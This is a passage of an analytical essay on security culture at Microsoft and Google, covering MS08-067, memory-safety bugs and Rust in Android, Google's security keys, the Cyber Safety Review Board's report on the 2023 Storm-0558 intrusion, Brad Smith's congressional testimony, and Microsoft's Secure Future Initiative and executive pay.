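Microsoft's *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (2008) shows that the other defences did better. An attacker who could reach the service needed no login on Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, but Vista and Server 2008 required one by default. The two newer systems also placed programs at random positions in memory, which made it hard to aim an attack. Howard added that the service restarted only twice after a crash on the newer systems, so an attacker had two guesses, while on older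 ones he could keep trying. The firewall that Microsoft had switched on in XP after Blaster also blocked the attack from outside, unless the owner had turned it off or was sharing files or a printer.

Howard concluded that the SDL had "categorically" not failed, since it aimed to reduce both the number of vulnerabilities and the harm from those it missed. This is too generous, because under that definition the SDL succeeds even when it misses a bug, as long as something else limits the harm. His case was strong for Vista and Server 2008, which had real extra protection that anyone could test, but weak for Server 2003, the product of the two-month halt. Vista had sold slowly, as Darknet Diaries notes, so most customers didn't have its protection when Conficker arrived.

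*MS08-067*, a conference talk by Mador, Childs and Misner, compared Conficker with Blaster, Sasser (April 2004) and Zotob (August 2005). If that list is complete, more than three years passed between Zotob and Conficker without a major new Windows worm. Better defaults and attackers' shift to web applications may each explain part of the gap.

### The 70% that training did not shift

By 2008, Howard had noticed that the vulnerabilities left in Windows were increasingly one-off mistakes. He took this as a sign that the SDL had removed many of the easy ones, but admitted that "you cannot train a developer to hunt for unique bugs".

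A later figure from Microsoft supports his pessimism. In February 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, said at the company's BlueHat conference in Israel that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety errors. The share had stayed near 70% for more than a decade. These errors let a program read or write memory it should not access, and the buffer overrun is the best-known kind.

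It is easy to read too much into this. If training and review had halved every kind of vulnerability, memory errors would still make up 70% of the remainder, so the figure doesn't prove that the SDL failed to reduce them. But Microsoft had aimed a great deal of the SDL at this class in particular, with its banned functions, annotations and code scanners, and one might have expected memory errors to fall faster than the rest. They probably didn't because C and C++, the languages of most of Windows, rely on the programmer to get each use of memory right. A trained programmer slips less often but still has thousands of chances to slip. (Researchers also hunt memory errors especially hard, since attackers value them, and that would keep the share high.)

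### Rust in Android

Google has tried changing the language instead. Rust gives programmers about as much control over the machine as C++ does, but its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Programmers can lift some of the restrictions inside blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Android's Rust code.

Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Its chart uses 70% as the industry norm, and Android was above that until 2021. The absolute numbers matter because a share can also fall when other kinds of bug become more common.

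Google did this by concentrating on new code rather than rewriting all its old code. By 2025, its engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the Android platform. Engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code, so the total number of flaws falls once new code stops adding more.

Vander Stoep claims that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code. Google had found one such vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had far longer to find the flaws in C and C++ code. But even if Android's Rust contained another 49 undiscovered vulnerabilities, the density would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the C and C++ figure.

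The one known case was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that Google caught and fixed before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on most phones anyway, because Android's default memory manager places inaccessible zones next to large blocks of memory, and a program that tries to access one crashes. Google was still trying to persuade phone makers to treat this memory manager as mandatory.

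Rust also saved time, which surprised Google. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but teams may have chosen Rust for tidier projects, which could explain some of the difference. If the result holds, it matters for security culture because developers on a deadline no longer have to give up speed for safety.

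Vander Stoep doesn't connect any of this to Aurora. His figures begin in 2019, ten years after the attack, and he presents Rust as an answer to the long record of memory errors in C and C++.

### Security keys for Google's staff

Phishing is closer to what happened in 2009, though not an exact match. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2017) described how Google gave its employees security keys. Staff had previously used one-time codes, which a phisher can defeat with a fake login page. The victim types the code into the page, and the phisher immediately enters it on the real site.

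A security key gives the employee nothing to type. When she registers it with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps the private number to itself and sends the public one to the site. A later login works like this:

1. The site sends the browser a random challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site it is really visiting.
3. The key checks that address against the one from registration. If they differ, it refuses.
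4. If they match, she touches the key, and it signs the challenge with the private number.
5. The site checks the signature with the public number and lets her in.

If a user lands on a copy of her bank's site at "bamk.com", she may not spot the wrong letter, but her security key won't log her in because the address doesn't match the one registered with the key. Lang and colleagues assumed that most users would fall for such a page, so the design doesn't depend on users noticing the fake.

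The study covered a two-year rollout to more than 50,000 employees. In measurements over two days, logging in, including entering the password, took much less time with a key than with a code. Many employees had a tiny key that stayed in the laptop and only needed a touch. About 3% of logins with codes failed, compared with none with keys. The company bought roughly two keys per employee and spent more on hardware than before, but its support staff estimated that the switch saved them thousands of hours a year.

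Google divided the number of support incidents by its total number of employees, including those who didn't yet have a key, so keys would have looked trouble-free at the start of the rollout whatever their quality. The later months are better evidence because most employees had switched by then, and codes still caused more incidents. The comparison was also not a randomised trial, and the two-day sample gave extra weight to people who logged in often and had more practice.

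The paper's abstract says the rollout showed an increase in security, but the paper doesn't count phished accounts. It calls the benefit "hard to quantify" because the benefit consists of things that didn't happen, and it offers the design itself as evidence of better security.

In July 2018, Google gave Krebs on Security (2018) a count of account takeovers. HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* summarised the statement as saying that all 85,000 workers had keys and that attackers had compromised no accounts since the rollout. The count could include only takeovers Google knew about, and Google gave no figure for earlier years. The period it covers is also uncertain. Krebs on Security says that employees relied on one-time codes until 2017, whereas Lang and colleagues show most of the company using keys by late 2015. Perhaps Google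 made keys compulsory only in 2017.

Lang and colleagues don't mention Aurora either. They cite later account thefts, including the 2014 leak of celebrities' photos. Security keys would not have kept the Aurora intruders out, because they got in through the browser without asking anyone for a password. Outsiders were separately reading activists' Gmail accounts, and keys might have helped those activists if the outsiders had got in by phishing.

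### When a count of zero is good evidence

Google's zero is a single number from the company's own spokesperson, but in one respect it is better evidence than Microsoft's fall from 40 bulletins to 9. The number of flaws discovered is roughly the number that exist multiplied by the share that people find. Microsoft's process was meant to reduce the number that exist, but nobody outside can measure the share found, so the total could have fallen because there were fewer flaws or because people found a smaller share of them. Similarly, if successful phishing attacks drop from 20 a year to 10 after anti-phishing training, employees may have become more careful, or phishers may have turned to other targets.

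Failure is easier to detect in a control that is meant to remove a whole class of attack. If security keys work as designed, no employee should lose an account to a fake login page, no matter how many employees phishers fool. A single confirmed case would show that the design or the rollout was flawed. One security bulletin would not be similar evidence against the SDL, because its founders always expected some flaws to get through.

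A count of zero isn't enough evidence of security, though, without a mechanism that explains it. IIS had no security bulletins in its first year on Windows Server 2003, but the engineer who announced this had "no doubt" that it still contained security defects. The security keys' record deserves more weight because anyone can check how the keys work, and because Google attracts so many attackers that it must have faced plenty of phishing attempts.

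The phishing count also covers only the attack that security keys prevent. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that malware on an employee's laptop can still misuse a session after she logs in. Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and bypass the login page, so it could have read Microsoft customers' email even if they had all used security keys.

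## What the Cyber Safety Review Board found by comparing cloud companies

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the best outside evidence on security culture in any of the three episodes. Unlike the engineers who wrote about their own companies, the board could ask Microsoft's competitors how they handled the same problem. Over about seven months it took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Oracle, several of the victims and US intelligence agencies.

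### A key that should have been retired

Microsoft made the stolen signing key in 2016 for its consumer accounts. Companies normally replace, or rotate, such keys at intervals so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation in its newer system for organisations, but staff still rotated keys manually and infrequently in the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old. Microsoft intended to automate rotation there too but had not done so.

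Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but according to the CSRB, unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer system delayed this. Then a major cloud outage, linked to the manual rotation process, led Microsoft to stop rotating consumer keys altogether that year. It had no automatic alarm to warn the responsible team that a working key was getting old, and the 2016 key still worked two years later.

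This decision illustrates security culture as what people do by habit under pressure. A botched rotation locks customers out at once, and managers hear about it the same day, whereas an old key does no visible harm until somebody steals it. A pause of a few weeks to prevent another outage might have been sensible, but once the outages stopped, nobody outside the security teams had much reason to ask when rotation would resume.

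Even so, the key should have given access only to consumers' email. Customers had asked for a single place where software could look up Microsoft's valid keys, so Microsoft provided a web address that listed the keys for both its consumer and enterprise systems. But it had not properly updated the libraries of ready-made code that programs used to check tokens, so they did not distinguish between the two kinds of key. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

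With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world, but it was selective. Besides the 22 organisations' mailboxes, the CSRB counted 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

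Microsoft could not tell the CSRB how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and was still investigating them nine months after the breach was discovered. Its staff suspected a link to an earlier break-in. In 2020 Microsoft had bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and given one of Affirmed's engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 already controlled that engineer's device. In 2021 the group used a token captured from the engineer to enter Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft had no direct evidence that the key was stolen this way.

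### An alarm that cost extra

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they got several alerts from a rule they had written and named Big Yellow Taxi. The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, and flagged unusual patterns. Although the rule had raised false alarms before and staff classed these alerts as only moderate, they investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

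They could do so only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the log. Few if any of the other victims had one, according to the CSRB. Microsoft switched the log on for the Commerce Department when it told the department that it was also a victim, but it could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty. It also spent the first two days gathering victims' devices, because Microsoft had at first wrongly suggested that the intruders were probably stealing tokens from phones and computers.

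The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later imitated the intrusion and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. So Microsoft already had a good way for customers to detect this attack, but charged extra for it. The CSRB said that this practice should stop. Customers who lacked the log did so because of a pricing decision, not an engineering mistake.

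Microsoft took ten days to understand how the intruders were getting into mailboxes. It assumed that they had stolen passwords or infected computers until 26 June, when staff saw that the intruders' tokens were signed with the 2016 key. The CSRB also says that Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and doesn't explain why the cancellation came first. Cancelling the key seems to have worked, because Microsoft almost immediately saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

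### The control that would have mattered most

The CSRB argued that Microsoft had several chances to prevent the intrusion. If Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished automating the rotation, or had an alarm for old keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If its services had distinguished between the two kinds of key, no organisation would have lost any email. If Microsoft had checked for tokens that did not match how it generated them, it could probably have stopped the intrusion or detected it without outside help.

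The claim about the alarm is too strong, because the people who received it would still have had to retire the key, and a recent outage had made the company wary of rotating keys.

The CSRB also listed controls that at least one large competitor already used. The table combines these with the controls that appear in the CSRB's reasoning.

| Control | Likely effect on this intrusion |
|---|---|
| Automatic key rotation | The 2016 key stops working, so the thief needs a newer one |
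| Alarm for old keys | None, unless staff then retire the key |
| Separating consumer from enterprise keys | Organisations' mailboxes stay closed; personal accounts remain exposed |
| A database of every token issued | Exchange Online refuses the forged tokens |
| A hidden mark in genuine tokens | Microsoft notices the forgeries, unless the thief copies the mark |
| A separate key for each customer | One stolen key opens one customer's mail |
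| Isolated storage for keys | The theft becomes harder, though nobody knows how it happened |
| Longer and fuller logs of access to keys | The intrusion still happens, but Microsoft may learn how the thief got the key |

The database was probably the best single control. The company records a unique number for each token it issues, then checks the record when somebody presents the token. The CSRB calls such tokens stateful. Festival staff could do the same by writing down the serial number of every wristband they hand out. A wristband made on a stolen machine would look perfect, but its number would not be on the list.

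Rotating keys would have been enough if the thief took the key in 2021 and used it in 2023. It would have helped much less if the thief took the key in the spring of 2023, or could return to steal the next one. A token database works in all these cases, as long as the intruder can't add entries to it. But the service has to check the database when people use their tokens, and the CSRB notes that the method does not work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider for logins.

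Separating the two kinds of key would probably have been the easiest way to reduce the harm, because Microsoft had always meant them to be separate. The Chinese hackers could not then have used an old key to read the State and Commerce Departments' mail.

### From technical errors to a verdict on culture

The CSRB gave seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. They aren't equally good evidence of what people at Microsoft habitually did.

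| Ground | What it shows about culture |
|---|---|
| Avoidable errors let the intrusion succeed | A good deal where somebody made a choice, as with rotation; little in the case of the library flaw, which was unknown until the intrusion |
| A customer, not Microsoft, detected it | That alarms were missing, but not why |
| Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked | A good deal, if those companies described them accurately |
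| An acquired company's compromised laptop got onto Microsoft's network | Something about how Microsoft checked acquisitions, from one case |
| Microsoft was slow to correct a false public explanation | A good deal, because people knew about the error and waited |
| A Russian group also broke in, as Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 | Possibly a pattern, but the CSRB did not investigate that intrusion |
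| Microsoft's products are so important that it must meet the highest standards | Nothing about conduct; it is a reason for demanding more |

Microsoft published the false explanation in a blog post on 6 September 2023. According to the post, the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and the key had ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that engineers use to find faults. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the engineer's compromised account could access it. Microsoft called this the most probable way the group had got the key.

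Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a dump containing the key. It admitted this to the CSRB in November but called the errors "not material". When the CSRB asked whether it would correct the post, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal legally privileged information. It added a correction on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions and eight days before the date on the CSRB's report. Until then, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

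The delay in correcting the web page is better evidence about habits than the old key is. Retiring the key risked another outage, but correcting the page carried no technical risk. However, executives and lawyers usually decide on public statements, so the delay may be weak evidence about engineers.

The CSRB conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable and based its verdict on all of them together. It described decisions at Microsoft that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It showed that Microsoft left the key in place for two years, but it did not say who had stopped the rotation or what alternatives they had considered, and it quoted no budgets or internal emails.

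The CSRB quoted Gates's 2002 memo at length and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". (It calls Gates the chief executive at the time, but Steve Ballmer already held that post.) "Drifted" is probably the wrong word for what happened to the keys, because the consumer identity system, which dated from around the time of the memo or earlier, had never had automatic rotation. Trustworthy Computing seems not to have reached this system. The passage that the CSRB quoted also asked staff both to protect important data and to minimise downtime, so the decision to stop rotating the keys after an outage could have been defended as following part of the memo.

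Two of the CSRB's recommendations to Microsoft concern what its leaders should do. The CSRB asked the chief executive and the board of directors to publish a plan for security reform with specific timelines, and to hold leaders at every level to it. Bell's May 2024 list had no such timelines, though he claimed to have matched every recommendation. The CSRB also said that Microsoft's leaders should consider giving new features a lower priority until security had improved substantially, a milder step than the 2002 halt in Windows development.

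### What Google, Amazon and Oracle did differently

The CSRB found that other cloud companies had redesigned their identity systems because of Operation Aurora, in which attackers targeted login systems. Google told the CSRB that it had rebuilt its own system to use stateful tokens, which have a database entry, as much as possible. It had also automated key rotation where it could and shortened how long it accepted the remaining stateless tokens. Google said the overhaul also included zero trust networks and hardware second factors. This adds some support for a link between Aurora and both BeyondCorp and the security keys, though the account again comes from Google, more than a decade after the attack.

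Amazon had gone further in avoiding the kind of token that Storm-0558 forged. Microsoft used bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Amazon Web Services gives each customer a unique key for every user or role. The customer's software derives a narrower key from it to sign each request, and never sends the original. A stolen request therefore authorises only the one action it was made for. Oracle's cloud requires every customer to have its own public and private keys and to sign each request with the private one.

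Google is the closest comparison to Microsoft, because it also runs email for both the public and organisations. Amazon's and Oracle's methods were made for software that sends requests to a cloud, which is rather different from a person reading email in a browser. The CSRB accepted that each company should choose a design that suits its customers.

The CSRB wrote that each control on its list was used by at least one large provider, which proves that the controls were technically feasible. It did not say that any provider used them all, so the list is not a description of Google or any other company. A company that combined Google's tokens, Amazon's request signing and Oracle's customer keys would be better protected than any of the three.

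The most damaging comparison is between two of Microsoft's own systems. Microsoft had automated key rotation in its enterprise system, so it knew how to do it and evidently thought it worth doing. The old consumer system was still due to get the same automation when the intruders arrived. Nobody at Microsoft had both the authority and the wish to finish the job by a certain date, and Google had found the same gap in the last stage of BeyondCorp.

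The CSRB also suggested that Microsoft and Google had faced the same attacker. Its summary says that the industry links Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, and its findings treat the link as fact. The section on the evidence is more careful, saying that Google's Threat Analysis Group had linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. The CSRB doesn't say whether that entity was a person, a company or a server. Microsoft considered Storm-0558 a distinct group with only minimal overlaps with other Chinese groups.

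If the link is real, the contrast is striking, because Google redesigned its login system after these attackers broke in and Microsoft still had not done so 14 years later. But the case against Microsoft is nearly as strong without the link, because every cloud provider had plenty of warning that capable attackers wanted to forge logins. Google disclosed the attack on itself in January 2010, and in 2011 intruders stole secrets behind the login codes of RSA, a security company with tens of millions of users.

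### Hindsight, selection and interested witnesses

Hindsight can make a security failure look like obvious carelessness, because investigators know which weakness mattered, whereas managers in 2021 had to choose among a great many. This objection has some force against the finding on the shared endpoint, because Microsoft had not known about the flaw, but little against the finding on the key. Microsoft had set the key's retirement date itself, so nobody needed hindsight to see that it was overdue.

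A more serious problem is that the CSRB examined Microsoft because Microsoft had failed. It had no comparable failure to investigate at Oracle or Amazon, where an equally thorough inspection might also have found forgotten keys. One of the CSRB's recommendations would partly address this problem. CISA would check every year which of the controls each major provider used and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

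The competitors also had an interest in the outcome. In its footnotes, the CSRB cites meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle as the sources for its descriptions of their systems, and it doesn't report testing those systems. Amazon's and Oracle's accounts are fairly reliable, because customers have to sign their requests using the methods described and would notice if the descriptions were false. Google's token database is harder for outsiders to check. Google was also the source for the link with Aurora.

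Microsoft complained about the CSRB's members as well as its witnesses. According to the transcript in Miller (2024), *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls*, Brad Smith confirmed to Congress in June 2024 that competitors had people on the board, which he called "probably a mistake". Later in the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner stated for the record that these members had taken no part in the findings, the final report or the recommendations.

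The list of participants supports Magaziner. Eight of the twelve were federal officials, from agencies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI. The other four came from a bank, a policy institute, Verizon and the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and none worked for a large cloud company. Heather Adkins of Google, who helped run the response to Aurora, was the CSRB's first deputy chair, but she isn't among the twelve. Dmitri Alperovitch, the deputy chair for this review, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security firm that competes with Microsoft and gave evidence to the review, though he had left it by then. These ties are a reason to read the report carefully, but the main facts about the key came from Microsoft.

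Robert Joyce, who had sat on the board for the National Security Agency, gave Microsoft some credit. Four days after the report's publication, he wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to clear up old technical problems and improve basic security.

The finding that Microsoft mismanaged its consumer signing keys is therefore about as well supported as such findings get. The conclusion about the culture of the whole company is weaker, because the CSRB generalized from one old system, one acquisition and one blog post. It may well be right, but to show this, the CSRB would have needed to examine teams that had not been breached.

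### Brad Smith's reply

Microsoft didn't contest the report in public. In his written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the CSRB had raised and said the company was acting on every recommendation that applied to it. He also wrote that he and Satya Nadella had discussed the criticism of Microsoft's culture and agreed that it mattered more than even the company's work on AI.

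Smith accepted the findings less fully in his spoken answers on 13 June. Representative Rob Menendez asked whether Microsoft had drifted from its 2002 standard, and Smith answered "No", according to the transcript given by Miller. This is hard to reconcile with accepting every finding, since the drift was one of the CSRB's main conclusions. Smith's alternative explanation was that Microsoft had hired so many security specialists that everyone else could come to think security was the specialists' job.

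His explanation is plausible, and it is a useful warning for any company that responds to an attack by hiring experts. It was also convenient for Microsoft, because having too many experts is a fault that reflects well on a company. But it doesn't explain the problem with the key very well, because managing signing keys is specialist work and the specialists who did it had stopped.

Smith was more defensive about detection. When Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the committee, pointed out that the State Department had found the intrusion, Smith replied that "that's the way it should work", because no single organisation can see everything. Thompson answered that the government was paying Microsoft to find intruders. Smith conceded more on the logs. He said he wished Microsoft had moved faster to provide them free, and attributed the delay to the cost of storing them.

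He said the uncorrected blog post was the part of the report that had surprised him most. His staff had told him that their theory of the cause had changed, but that the change gave customers nothing to act on. He told the committee that he had objected to this answer inside the company, and that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few". The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described his testimony as part acceptance of responsibility and part deflection. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures* (2024) emphasised the acceptance.

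In an addendum to his testimony, Smith reported that Microsoft's directors had approved a new pay rule the day before the hearing. From July 2024, one third of the individual performance element in each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity alone. An outside party would independently assess the company's progress. All other employees would have to discuss security in their twice-yearly reviews with their managers.

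Magaziner asked how large the individual element was. According to Miller, Smith wasn't sure but guessed 15 or 20% of the cash portion, and much less once shares were included. If his guess is right, security determines about 5 to 7% of a senior leader's cash pay and a smaller part of the total. Smith replied that executives like to get good grades. That may be true, but revenue and profit could easily affect their income more.

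Magaziner also noted that a cash bonus would be hard to recover once paid, and a security failure may come to light only years later. Under a rule like this one, for example, the executive responsible for stopping key rotation in 2021 could have collected two annual bonuses before anyone learned that the key had been stolen.

He then read from an article that the investigative news organisation ProPublica had published that morning. In it, a former employee said that people at Microsoft were promoted for releasing "the new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs. Smith said he had not yet had time to read the article. The CSRB's report lacks this kind of inside testimony on incentives, although the remark is one person's view.

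### The dismissal of the board

Representative Andrew Garbarino noted at the hearing that the CSRB had no basis in statute and could use only what people chose to give it. In the transcript published by Miller, Smith warned that the next company might be less willing to cooperate than Microsoft if competitors used the results against it. Thompson threatened close scrutiny, and wider powers for the CSRB, if any company refused.

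The question soon lapsed. On 20 January 2025 Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. In his memo, Huffman wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources" and told the outgoing members they were welcome to reapply.

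SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that some observers had considered the board one of CISA's few successes. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with two other DHS advisory committees, argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the dismissals were purely political and would lead to committees that told DHS what it wanted to hear.

At the time, the CSRB was in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any new members would have to start again almost from nothing. A dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years just to work out how to run an investigation. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge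 DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that Senator Mark Warner and other lawmakers later urged the department to re-establish the board.

The Microsoft report was the CSRB's third and appears to be the last one it finished. In his testimony, Smith invited CISA, acting on the CSRB's behalf, to Microsoft's headquarters for a detailed briefing on how the company was carrying out the recommendations. Seven months later, the people who wrote the recommendations no longer had any official role in checking whether Microsoft followed them.

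## What Microsoft reports about its Secure Future Initiative

After the CSRB's members lost their posts, Microsoft itself gave the fullest account of whether it was following their advice. It published progress reports on SFI in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The reports give plenty of detail on how much work Microsoft assigned and how many of its systems now follow the new rules, but much less on whether the company has become harder to break into.

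### Six pillars and about 28 objectives

SFI rests on three principles, according to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024). Teams should put security first when they design a product (secure by design), turn protections on without any effort from the customer (secure by default), and keep improving controls once the product is running (secure operations). Product teams apply these principles through the SDL, which has been mandatory since 2004.

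Microsoft divides the engineering work into six pillars, each with its own objectives. One pillar concerns tenants, which are organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud, each with its own users and settings. Microsoft's employees had created millions of tenants, many for tests. The table gives counts of the objectives in a list that Microsoft keeps for customers.

| Pillar | Objectives | Example of what it requires |
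|---|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | 7 | Signing keys stay in protected hardware and change automatically |
| Tenants and production systems | 6 | Teams delete tenants and apps that nobody uses |
| Networks | 4 | A central inventory covers every device on the production network |
| Engineering systems | 5 | Programmers prove they are present before their code goes live |
| Monitoring and detection | 4 | Services keep security logs for at least two years |
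| Response and remediation | 3 | Teams fix serious cloud vulnerabilities within a time limit |

That makes 29, although both of Microsoft's 2025 progress reports give the total as 28. The list repeats part of one objective's description under another, so an editing mistake may explain the difference.

Microsoft presents an objective to engineers as a "standard", a rule that all products or infrastructure must meet. Many standards start as "paved paths", tools or methods that Microsoft only recommends. For each standard, Microsoft provides compliant templates for new projects, uses automatic checks to keep those projects compliant, and searches its inventory for older systems that don't comply.

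Suppose an engineer starts a new cloud service. She creates it from a template, which records who owns it. If she leaves a password in the code, the system blocks it from being stored. Her access token for the code systems expires after seven days. Before her change goes live, she has to prove that she is physically present, so that someone who has stolen her login can't add code. She can work on live systems only from a locked-down computer. If her team also maintains an older service, security tasks appear in the team's work queue, and managers can track them on a dashboard.

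These checks are small release gates. Each one blocks a single unsafe step without anyone having to argue with a product manager, but none determines whether a whole product is safe enough to ship.

Microsoft wrote in 2024 that developers tend to work around a security rule when it slows them down, so every standard should also save them time. Google had reasoned similarly with BeyondCorp. The approach makes sense for logins and templates, but it doesn't help a team that can only make its product safe by dropping a feature or missing a deadline.

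### Deputies, the council and performance reviews

In September 2024 Microsoft had 13 deputy chief information security officers (deputy CISOs) for areas such as the Azure cloud platform, gaming, identity and AI. By April 2025 it had 14, all of whom had listed and ranked the risks in their areas, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft later added three more deputy CISO functions, including one for suppliers and one for European cybersecurity law, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025).

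The deputies and the chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, formed a Cybersecurity Governance Council. It is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk and works with engineering leaders to decide which SFI tasks come first. The council reports to Tsyganskiy, who reports to the senior leadership team and the board. Microsoft also says it holds the weekly leadership reviews and quarterly board updates that Bell had announced.

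The deputy is supposed to know an engineer's product and be senior enough to get security work into her team's plan. But the deputies for engineering divisions report into those divisions, much like the arrangement that critics disliked when Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group in 2014. The council at least gives deputies another way to reach top leadership. Microsoft describes the council without mentioning any power to stop a release.

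Since July 2024 every employee has also had security as a "Core Priority" in performance reviews. NBC Los Angeles reported that Microsoft considers security contributions when it sets ordinary employees' pay. Engineers will have to tell their managers what they did for security, which should give them a reason to fix old weaknesses instead of putting them off. They could also end up copying the same sentence from one review to the next. A good test of the policy would be how many people lost part of a bonus over a security lapse or earned more by fixing something, but Microsoft's 2024 report and its summaries of later reports don't include those numbers.

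### What security is worth in an executive's pay

When Congress asked Brad Smith in June 2024 how much pay the new rule would affect, he could only guess. Microsoft's proxy statement from that autumn, the *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, allows a better estimate because it tells shareholders how the company pays its top executives.

In fiscal 2024, which ended that June, 70% of Nadella's cash bonus depended on revenue and operating income. The other 30% depended on the directors' assessment of his work in three categories, none of which was security. For fiscal 2025, Microsoft merged two of the categories and added one for security. Smith had told Congress that security would count for a third of that 30%, which makes it 10% of Nadella's whole cash bonus.

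Nadella's target bonus was three times his salary of $2.5 million, or $7.5 million. Security was therefore worth $750,000 if he scored 100% on it. Scores range from 0 to 200%, so his security score could change his bonus by at most $1.5 million. That is about 1.6% of his total pay for fiscal 2025, which Windows Central puts at $96.5 million.

This estimate assumes that the 70/30 split and the target bonus stayed the same in fiscal 2025, and the published results support that. GeekWire reports a financial score of 117%, an operational score of 151.67% and a bonus of $9.56 million. With the earlier split and target, those scores give almost exactly that bonus.

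For the other top executives, the directors' assessment determined half of the bonus in fiscal 2024. If that share also carried over, security determines about a sixth of the bonus. Smith's target bonus was two and a half times his salary, so security would account for about 12% of his salary and target bonus combined, roughly twice the share his guess to Congress implied.

However, shares made up more than 80% of these executives' target pay on average. The performance-based share awards for fiscal 2024 depended on four measures of revenue growth and on the number of visits to LinkedIn. The changes Microsoft described for fiscal 2025 concerned consumer revenue and LinkedIn, not security.

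The largest cut in pay over security happened outside this formula. Under the formula, Nadella would have received $10.66 million for fiscal 2024, the year of the CSRB's report, with an above-target score in every category. He asked the board for less, and it approved $5.2 million, according to Fortune (2024). The cut was about 6% of the total pay he would otherwise have received, and more than three times the largest difference that the new security score could make. Even so, his total pay rose from $48.5 million to more than $79 million, GeekWire reported. The cut shows that Nadella accepted some personal responsibility, but because it was voluntary, it is poor evidence that the pay rule works.

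His operational score in fiscal 2025 was the same, to two decimal places, as in the year before security had its own category. Microsoft will publish its proxy statement for fiscal 2026 before the shareholders' meeting, which is scheduled for 8 December 2026 according to the company's *Form 10-K* (2026).

Microsoft can also take back executives' pay after misconduct or a correction to its accounts. Forgetting to replace a signing key may involve neither, so this policy doesn't fully address Representative Magaziner's objection that security failures can come to light years after a bonus is paid.

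The pay rule is meant to give vice-presidents a reason to take engineers off feature work when they are needed for security work. The weekly reviews probably motivate them more, since so little money is at stake and few executives want to explain to Nadella every week why their division is behind.

### The figures in the four reports

The table lists the main figures from the four reports. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from the summaries Microsoft published with the reports and from its list of objectives. A dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

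| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent of full-time engineers | 34,000 | 34,000 for 11 months | 35,000 | – |
| Objectives at target | – | – | – | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | – | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | – | 11 | 12 | 12 |
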